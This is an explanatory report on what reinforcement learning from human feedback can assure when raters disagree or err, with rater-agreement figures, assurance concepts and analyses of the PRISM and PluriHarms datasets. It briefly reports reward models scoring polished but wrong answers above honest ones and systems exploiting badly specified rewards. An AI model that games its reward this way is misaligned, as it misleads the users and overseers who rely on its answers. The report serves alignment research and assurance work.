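# What reinforcement learning from human feedback can and cannot assure when human judgments are inconsistent or wrong

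## How human judgments become training, and what assurance means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Raters, usually contractors for the company that builds the model, read the model's answers and record which they think are better. A second model learns to predict those judgments. The first model then trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

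Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew out of the difficulty of writing a reward function, the rule that ordinary reinforcement learning uses to turn behaviour into a score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that success in many tasks is hard to define formally, and that systems trained on a badly specified reward tend to find loopholes in it. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question, but people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Two research groups independently proposed learning from such comparisons in 2011, and the success of ChatGPT made the approach famous a decade later.

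RLHF is now one part of a longer process. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the training that follows a model's initial training on web text into three parts: instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. To show the effect of the whole process, he gave the raw model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to discuss plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through RLHF and the other stages, answered in two sentences.

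The human judgments used in RLHF are often inconsistent and sometimes wrong. This affects two claims differently, though discussions of RLHF tend to merge them. The first, that RLHF improves a model's average behaviour, has good evidence behind it. The second is that RLHF gives an organisation grounds to rely on a model in a particular deployment. A company that connects a chatbot to its payroll system needs the second claim to be true, and evidence for the first does not establish it.

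### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a programmer asks a model, "My website builds its database query by pasting the user's text into a string. How do I stop injection attacks?" In an injection attack, an intruder types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. The model produces two answers. Answer A takes four lines to recommend parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text cannot run as a command. Answer B is a page long, with headings, sample code and a confident tone, and offers a home-made filter that deletes quotation marks and suspicious words. A is the better advice because attackers have many ways to write a command that such a filter will miss.

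Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and each choice becomes a preference label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the system to imitate, which gave the researchers a reasonable starting model. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

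The second step fits the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. To connect numbers with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out together with the rest of the standard pipeline. In this model the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

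$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 means an even split, a difference of 1 means that about 73% of choices go to A, and a difference of 3 means about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

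$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *x* is the question, *y_w* the answer the rater chose, *y_l* the answer the rater rejected, and 𝔼 the average over all comparisons. If a rater chose A and the reward model scores A higher by 1, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. If the model scores B higher by 1, the loss is 1.31, and training shifts the scores toward putting A ahead.

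Suppose ten raters label the pair, and seven choose A and three choose B. A reward model fitted only to this pair would minimise its loss where σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.7, which is a difference of about 0.85. That difference in scores reflects how the vote split, but not why three people chose B or whether any of the ten knew what a parameterised query is.

Another limit is mathematical, and better raters would not remove it. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the rewards of every answer to a question leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Comparisons between answers therefore determine only the differences between their rewards. If both answers to the programmer's question were dangerous, raters would still pick one, and the reward model would learn to score that one higher. A high score means that an answer is better than the alternatives raters saw, but it may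 still be unacceptable.

### From scores to a policy

In the third step the developer trains the policy, the model that users will eventually talk to. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

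The first part is the average reward of the policy π. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model π_ref. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift by averaging, over the policy's answers, the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The developer sets β, the strength of the penalty.

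The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that raters judged. Rafailov and colleagues give this reason and add that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues used it to limit over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a higher reward-model score still corresponds to a better answer. They also mixed ordinary text prediction into the training because RLHF alone had lowered the model's results on several public language tests.

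The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by *e* raised to the power of reward divided by β, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model can give only answers A and B, each half the time, and A's reward is higher by the 0.85 that came out of the seven-to-three vote. With β = 1, the trained policy gives A 70% of the time, matching the vote. With β = 0.5 it gives A 84% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9%. A weak penalty can therefore make the policy give the majority's answer almost every time, and a user who reads that answer can't tell that the raters disagreed.

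Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the starting model's. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the policy, which raises the probability of answers that raters chose relative to those they rejected. DPO uses the same labels, so mistakes in them affect the trained model too. It has no separate reward model to test on its own, and Kaufmann and colleagues count such testing among the benefits of the two-stage design.

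### Random error, shared error and value disagreement

Labels can be wrong, or seem wrong, for reasons that call for different remedies. The simplest is random error, as when a tired rater means to choose A but clicks B. Such slips have no common direction, so averaging over several raters reduces their effect. If each rater independently picks the right answer 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of eleven about 99%. A reward model does some of this averaging as it fits thousands of similar pairs, even when the developer buys only one label for each.

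Averaging doesn't fully remove the effect of random errors. If one label in ten flips by accident, a true split of 90 to 10 appears as 82 to 18, and the fitted difference in reward shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.5, though the right answer still gets the higher reward.

When raters share an error, their mistakes push the result in the same direction. Most people who label chatbot answers are not security specialists, and answer B, with its headings and its page of code, may well look more careful to them. Suppose each rater has only a 30% chance of recognising that A is better. A majority of eleven is then right about 8% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Adding raters makes the wrong result more likely, and the policy then trains towards B just as it would have trained towards A. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper,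 Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that raters' mistakes can correlate in practice. Ignorance need not be the cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that working conditions shift the same rater's judgment over time, in ways that correlate and carry through into the reward model.

In a value disagreement, neither rater has made a mistake. Suppose a student asks how a known flaw in an old home router works. One rater prefers a full explanation, because people who defend networks need to understand such flaws. Another prefers a short answer that points to the software update, because thousands of those routers are still in use. Both read carefully and would give the same label again tomorrow. Their disagreement remains when their votes are averaged with everyone else's. The resulting score reflects either the standard that more of the hired raters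 support or a midpoint that neither of these two holds. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) connects this problem to language research that treats disagreement among annotators as a possible sign of ambiguity or plural values, and contrasts that approach with the usual RLHF practice of fitting one reward model to the pooled judgments.

Averaging reduces only random error, and a developer cannot tell from the labels alone why raters disagreed. A six-to-four split gives a reward difference of about 0.41 whether four raters were careless, six were misled by the same confident tone, or the panel held two defensible views about disclosure. To distinguish these cases, the developer also needs repeat labels from the same rater, an expert's verdict, or the raters' reasons.

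The division between noise and shared error may be too simple. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference, because people will answer questions they have no opinion on. They also find that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets tends in a particular direction. Variation that a developer has treated as noise can therefore contain shared error.

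### Measuring agreement

Developers and researchers usually describe the quality of labels by inter-rater agreement, the extent to which different raters give the same label to the same item. Four statistics are common:

- Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label; on a choice between two answers, a value near 50% is what coin-tossing would produce.
- Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance from how often each rater uses each label; a value near zero means that the raters agree no more than chance would have them agree.
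- Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it copes with many raters, missing labels and ordered scales; a value near zero means that the labels fit the items about as well as if someone had shuffled them.
- The intraclass correlation (ICC), for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items; a low value means that most of the variation comes from who did the rating, or from noise.

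The correction for chance makes a large difference when one label is rare, as "unsafe" often is. If two raters each mark 95% of answers as safe and 5% as unsafe at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa will be zero. A report of 90% agreement on a safety label therefore means little unless it also states how often each label occurred.

Agreement also measures consistency, not correctness. Low agreement could equally reflect random error or disagreement about values. High agreement could equally come from a panel of experts who all prefer parameterised queries or a panel of laypeople who all prefer the filter. Shared error is more dangerous for a security product than random error or value disagreement, and it can raise all of these statistics.

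### What assurance requires

"Assurance" has a fixed meaning in engineering. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary part of standard 15026, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in almost the same words for security and privacy claims in its glossary, and notes that assurance comes from techniques that generate credible evidence.

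Assurance therefore depends on the claim, which ISO defines as a true-or-false statement that an unambiguously defined property will stay within certain limits, for a certain time and under stated conditions. A claim need not promise perfection, since it can include limits on the uncertainty. One example is "Fewer than one in 10,000 password-reset emails will go to the wrong address this year, provided that the staff directory is up to date." "The model is safe" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't define "safe" or state any limits, duration or conditions.

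RLHF results usually show that a model has improved on average. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, the model they started from. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This is solid evidence of improvement, and raters who had produced none of the training data shared the preference. The researchers also reported that the model "still makes simple mistakes". The evidence supports the claim that the model fails less often, on average, on prompts like those OpenAI's customers had sent. A security team, however, has to decide whether a system will stay within limits under the team's own conditions, which may include someone trying to make it exceed them.

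More testing only partly closes the gap. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000 on prompts drawn from the same source as the tests. An attacker instead searches for prompts that cause failures and reuses them. ISO calls a failure systematic if it consistently occurs under particular conditions, so that someone can reproduce it by recreating them. A reward model with a shared error is a plausible source of such failures. If raters reliably preferred the home-made filter, the policy will recommend filters whenever a question resembles the programmer's, even if such questions rarely appear in the test set.

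Organisations that need assurance write their reasoning down in an assurance case, which ISO defines as an auditable document that sets out an argument, based on tangible evidence, for a claim in a given context. A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The danger that remains after all the safeguards is called residual risk, and somebody has to accept it. RLHF results can serve as evidence in an assurance case, but the organisation must still explain how average behaviour on the developer's prompts supports the claim about this particular system.

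### The position of the downstream security team

The people who have to make that argument often had no part in training the model. A downstream security team protects a product or an organisation that uses another company's model. The team might work for a bank that uses an assistant in customer service, or for a software firm whose programmers let a model write code.

Such a team can read what the developer publishes, send the model as many test prompts as the budget allows, and log what the model does in use. It also controls which documents the model can read, which tools it can call, and which actions need a person's approval. ISO counts equipment, software, documentation and personnel as parts of a complete system, so by that definition much of the system belongs to the team, even though the model does not.

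The team normally cannot see the labels. It does not know who the raters were, how many of them understood security, what they were instructed to prioritize, or how often they disagreed on questions like the team's. It cannot query the reward model or find out how strong the KL penalty was, and it may not know which labels came from people and which from AI judges. Downloadable weights do not help much, because they contain the result of the training but no record of the labels. Developers could publish more of this information, and Casper and colleagues have proposed standards for disclosing it.

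The instructions given to raters can change how a team reads a result. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also initially asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. A bank's security team knows how its customers and staff will use the output, but it has no part in the labelling.

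When a company rents a model over the internet, the developer can also retrain it. After an update, the team has to check whether the evidence it gathered on the earlier version still holds. ISO expressly excludes the assurance of services in continuous operation from this part of its standard.

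## How often the raters behind InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant agreed

Security teams that use another developer's model rarely learn how often its raters agreed, but the developers of several models from 2020 to 2023 published agreement figures and described how they hired and instructed the raters. Two people judging the same pair of answers typically agreed about three times in four.

### Recruiting and instructing the raters

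In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Raters in an earlier project had liked summaries that its researchers considered fairly poor, so this team kept close control over the labelling. The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing instructions. They then hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, and gave them paid training that sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept only the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, each rater wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. The researchers also held office hours and fired the weakest performers.

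InstructGPT's raters had to handle a much wider range of requests, some of them sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates to flag sensitive text and rank answers, then compared the results with the researchers' own judgments. They also scored each candidate's written answers to delicate requests and asked which cultural groups' sensitive topics the candidate could recognise. They looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but the final choice was subjective. Of the raters who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

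Anthropic's researchers took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller one with stricter checks. Most of the data came from American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. When the researchers reviewed the workforce, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep mainly by how well and how variedly people wrote in their conversations with the model, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select for agreement or expect raters to do much fact-checking.

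Meta collected far more labels, about 1.4 million comparisons, for the chatbot in *Llama 2* (2023). Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and recorded whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. They followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. In 35% of the safety comparisons both answers were unsafe, and the rater still had to pick one. Meta left out every pair in which a rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that people would prefer the safer answer. The reward model was therefore not trained on the choices that contradicted this assumption.

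### The agreement each programme measured

| Programme | Who judged the same items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | A rater and a researcher | 77% |
| OpenAI's summaries | Two researchers | 73% |
| OpenAI's summaries | Two raters, on training data | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Two raters who produced training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Two raters who produced none | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's assistant | A rater and a researcher | about 63% |
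| Llama 2 | Three raters, in the final evaluation | 0.37 to 0.55 (Gwet's AC2) |

These figures can't be used to rank the programmes, because each team measured something different. Gwet's AC2 corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, so 0.55 doesn't mean raters agreed 55% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons in which either person had no preference, which probably raised their percentages. Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which its researchers suspected were unrepresentative.

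Agreement also depends on how hard the comparison is. Meta's lowest agreement values came from comparisons between chatbots of similar quality, and its highest from those with a clear winner. At OpenAI, the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest summary comparisons and 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. The discussion may have corrected careless reading, or it may have led the researchers to adopt a shared convention.

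Both OpenAI teams selected raters partly for agreeing with the researchers, so this selection could have produced some of the agreement they measured. It cannot explain all of that agreement, because the InstructGPT raters who contributed no training data took no screening test and still agreed with each other more often than the screened raters did.

InstructGPT improved greatly on GPT-3 even though its raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Raters preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 worked examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Raters can strongly prefer one model overall and still disagree often. If every rater independently had an 85% chance of choosing InstructGPT's answer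 on every prompt, two raters would agree on about 75% of prompts (0.85² + 0.15²).

### Two explanations for 73%

Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that each rater misses it at the same rate *e*, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73$$

which gives an error rate of about 16%. More raters would then help a great deal. A majority of three would be wrong about 7% of the time and a majority of five about 3%. A perfect reward model, one that always scored the better answer higher, would match 84% of single labels, because the other 16% would be slips.

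Now suppose instead that raters all agree on a share *s* of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest. They agree by luck on half of the coin-toss pairs, so

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.73$$

and *s* is 46%. On the remaining 54% of pairs, a hundred raters would settle nothing. A perfect reward model could match only 73% of single labels, since nobody can predict a coin toss.

InstructGPT's reward model matched 72.4% of the labels from raters whose data it was trained on, and 69.6% of those from raters whose data it had not seen. If raters disagreed because of slips, the reward model still had a lot to learn, but if they disagreed because they were choosing at random, it had already learned nearly everything it could from the labels. A developer who knew only that raters agreed 73% of the time could not tell whether to spend the next year's budget on a better reward model or on clearer instructions.

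Other measurements suggest a mixture of slips and coin tosses. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer from three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If coin tosses explained all the disagreement, agreement would not have risen, because a majority of three tosses is still random. Independent slips would have raised it to about 78%, assuming that researchers slip as often as raters, so the result favours slips, at least for summaries. In Meta's data, however, the helpfulness reward model matched raters on 80.7% of pairs where they had marked one answer as significantly better, 67.5% where they had marked it as better, 60.9% where they had marked it as slightly better, and 54.7% where the difference was negligible or they were unsure. A single error rate for all pairs doesn't fit that pattern well, and the labels on the closest pairs look much more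 like coin tosses.

An even split can also hide a disagreement about standards. Stiennon and colleagues print a post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress, with two summaries that split seven raters four to three. In the summary that won, she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says in the post. The other summary is entirely accurate but misses the main point. The researchers told raters to give more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy, but warned them that there were no fixed rules for trading one against the other, so all seven may have read carefully and still disagreed.

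Neither explanation allows for shared error. The equation for independent slips has a second solution, an error rate of 84%. Raters who are wrong 84% of the time agree with each other as often as raters who are right 84% of the time, and a majority of three would be wrong 93% of the time. An error rate that high is implausible on ordinary questions but possible on specialised ones like the programmer's.

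Instructions can also push every rater in the same direction. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged like this partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what a model knows. Raters who followed that instruction would have agreed with each other, and the reward model would have learned to score vague answers too highly.

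Anthropic's reward model made a more serious error on a test about honesty. The question was how American presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The other was fluent and well organised, but wrongly gave the number of electors as 270, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher. In its other confident mistakes on the test, it also scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest but unhelpful one. Anthropic's staff had written the fluent answer, so it may have differed from anything in the training data, and raters might not have made the same choice. The example still shows that a reward model can agree well with people on average and be confidently wrong about a particular kind of answer.

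### An audit of Anthropic's comparisons

Anthropic released many of its labels, so outside researchers can examine them. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) audited 160,800 of these labeled comparisons together with two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both models were trained on other datasets, but only one was also trained on Anthropic's comparisons, so the audit could measure what those comparisons added.

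The reward model trained without Anthropic's data gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen in 57% of pairs. With the data, that share rose to 74%. In the remaining 26%, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher, even though it had trained on those comparisons. In 8% of all pairs, the model trained without the data had matched the human choice but the model trained with it did not.

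A mismatch could mean that the reward model had failed to learn or that the label was wrong. To investigate, Revel and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 Turbo mark each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used these marks to work out which answer it favoured. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models had agreed with it, but on only 34% of the pairs where both had disagreed with it. They conclude that noisy labels cause part of the problem. That is plausible, but GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could share a preference that people do not have, in which case their agreement would wrongly suggest that the raters had made a mistake.

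If Anthropic's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, a perfect reward model would still fail to match 16% to 27% of single labels. The audit's main figure, a 26% mismatch, could therefore come from a poor reward model, from disagreement among raters, or from both.

Revel and colleagues also estimated which qualities raised an answer's score. Before the reward model was trained on Anthropic's comparisons, it scored harmless answers on average 0.85 points lower than otherwise similar harmful ones. After training, it scored them 2.09 points higher, a preference Anthropic wanted its raters to teach. Eloquence added 1.40 points before training and 0.81 after, so the scores still depended partly on style. When the researchers rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the model's scores matched the human labels less often.

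### How many raters an item needs

Three raters per item, the number Meta used in its final evaluation, sounds like a reasonable check. Yet the rate at which three raters all agree adds nothing to the agreement rate between two. With only two possible labels, either all three raters agree or exactly two of them do, so the rate for pairs fixes the rate for threes. Larger panels separate slips from coin tosses:

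| Raters per pair | All agree, if disagreement comes from independent slips | All agree, if it comes from coin tosses on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 42% | 49% |
| 10 | 17% | 46% |

Research on evaluation also supports larger panels. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The researchers built a simulator of human ratings from five real datasets on toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They simulated ratings for two models, one worse than the other by a controlled amount, and tested thousands of ways to divide a budget between items and raters. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few for reproducible comparisons, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten.

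About 1,000 ratings in total were often enough if the researchers balanced the number of items well against the number of ratings per item, but a much larger collection could fall short if they balanced it badly. A developer checking whether a model matches the majority view does better with many items and a few ratings of each, while one studying how opinion is spread does better with fewer items and many more ratings of each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total, as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison between models more reproducible.

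These results apply to tests of finished models. When labels are collected for training, money spent on repeating a label can't be spent on labelling a new prompt. Both OpenAI teams usually bought one label per comparison, to save money or time. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing raters with poor agreement did not help their reward model, and that including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them. Buying single labels may therefore be a sensible way to improve average behaviour. However, for most comparisons nobody knows whether a second rater would have disagreed, and a security team would want to know that about the questions its own users ask.

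*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) notes that public benchmarks often omit the identifiers that would link all the ratings from one person. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a few careless raters caused most of the disagreement, or look for raters who contradict themselves. The paper also finds that researchers need larger budgets to obtain significant results once they account for differences between raters.

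Some newer datasets use few human labels. Language models produced the preference labels in *TaP* (2025), and people judged a random sample of 300 prompts, each with two answers. The researchers concluded that the models' labels reliably reflected human preferences. A sample of that size can estimate overall agreement to within about five or six percentage points. But if 1% of the prompts were security questions, the sample would contain about three, far too few to support a claim about security advice.

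### The conditions raters work under

Raters' accounts suggest some reasons for poor labels. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* reports that people who had worked on training AI complained to the Guardian of unclear instructions, too little training and deadlines too short for careful work. Some had to assess answers to medical questions without medical qualifications. SlashGear's writer had done similar work for outside contractors, recognised the complaint about time, and never knew which company's model the work was for.

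A few interviews cannot show how common these conditions are or how much they change a model. People with good experiences may also have less reason to contact a newspaper. The raters who answered OpenAI's survey during the InstructGPT project mostly enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found it repetitive. But only 19 people replied, and they worked on a small project whose researchers answered questions in a shared chat room.

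How raters are paid can also affect quality. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour. Anthropic's researchers found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid per task. But Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total.

When every rater has too little time, they may all skip the same step, so time pressure may cause shared errors as well as random ones. They might skip checking sources, for example, because that takes longer than judging whether an answer reads well. Anthropic's raters, who were not expected to check many facts, often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

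## Raters who contradict themselves in the PRISM and PluriHarms data

Two raters who choose different answers may both have good reasons, but a rater who gives the same answer two very different scores is harder to defend. Researchers seldom check for this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported test-retest reliability, which is how consistently a rater gives the same item the same label on a second occasion. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for the paper measured it.

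Having raters label the same pairs twice would help explain agreement rates like the 73% among InstructGPT's raters. If independent mistakes or random guesses caused all the disagreement, a rater would match her own earlier choices only 73% of the time. If the raters instead had different but stable standards, each would repeat nearly all of her earlier choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. They argue that developers should check whether a label expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

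### The two datasets and the 15-point threshold

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. In each conversation, the participant wrote a prompt, received up to four answers from different models, and placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation and gave two answers at every later turn. The researchers steered many conversations towards personal values and controversial subjects, and gave participants no guidelines on what made an answer good.

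For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 according to how harmful a helpful answer would be. A language model had turned each of 5,692 seed requests into 11 versions, graded from harmless to plainly harmful. An algorithm then picked the final 150, with at most two from any seed. It favoured borderline cases, taking 64% of the prompts from the middle three levels.

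PluriHarms raters saw each prompt only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats. They used a model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 for identical prompts. Two prompts rated by the same person became a candidate pair if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings.

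### What the inconsistency rates count

By this rule, raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). Ghafouri and colleagues put the typical rater's own inconsistency rate at 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. Some cases were extreme. One person scored the same polite reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another asking for much the same thing in different technical terms.

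The PRISM rates are weaker evidence of self-contradiction than they look, because the matching rule compared only prompts. The rater had scored the same answer twice in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. The other 71 involved different answers, and a person can reasonably like one answer more than another. Ghafouri and colleagues don't say how many of the consistent pairs had identical answers, so readers cannot calculate how often raters were inconsistent when they scored the same answer twice.

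The 56.4% probably comes from a different set of pairs. It is close to the 54.9% reported in the paper's appendix for a pool of 43,933 pairs. The appendix also mentions an earlier finding that only 27% of PRISM raters had any inconsistent pair. If that finding referred to the 683 pairs, the typical rater's inconsistency rate on them would be zero. In PRISM, one person scores several models' answers to the same prompt, which produces tens of thousands of pairs. If the larger pool contains many of these, much of the 56.4% is ordinary preference between answers.

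PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as how graphic the request was. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt the researchers also considered more harmful. The three pairs they judged equivalent are a fairer test, and on these, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30.

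| Subject of the equivalent pair | Average harm score for each wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Sabotaging a reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Raters contradicted themselves at similar rates on the app and reactor pairs, but the average score changed much more on the reactor pair. On the app question, over a fifth of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, yet the averages differ by about one point because the changes nearly cancelled out, as random errors do. On the reactor question, the average moved by 15 points, so the wording shifted many raters' scores in the same direction, which is the effect of a shared error.

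The reactor prompts may not have been equivalent. Two prompts that similar probably came from the same seed, and Li and colleagues had instructed their model to make the versions of each seed differ in harm. One member of Ghafouri's team decided which pairs counted as equivalent, and the team acknowledges that independent checks would strengthen the result. A follow-up survey of 15 people tested two reworded pairs and found a statistically significant shift on one pair.

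Studies with planned repeat ratings have produced mixed results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale, though one point is a quarter of the scale's range and would have counted as inconsistent in PRISM. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with their own old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42, and with each other's new scores at 0.68.

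### Opinions formed in the act of answering

Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea that people answer questions they have no opinion on to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Later surveys that offered "I don't know" got markedly different results.

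Another explanation comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often build a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. A person may choose A over B and then give B the higher score on a numerical scale. People also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, though the two mean the same thing. Such a judgment is real when the person makes it, but a different wording may bring other considerations to mind.

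Ghafouri and colleagues derived four types of response from this research. They applied these types to the 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt.

| Type of response | How it arises | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but must give a score | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
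| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | Ask the question more carefully |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task or does not read the answer | 4 | Repair the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may still be unsettled | 1 | Train on it |

The greeting that received scores of 10, 50 and 100 counts as a non-attitude. One person gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model. This counts as a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. The artifacts include a score of 91 for an answer that only repeated the user's words.

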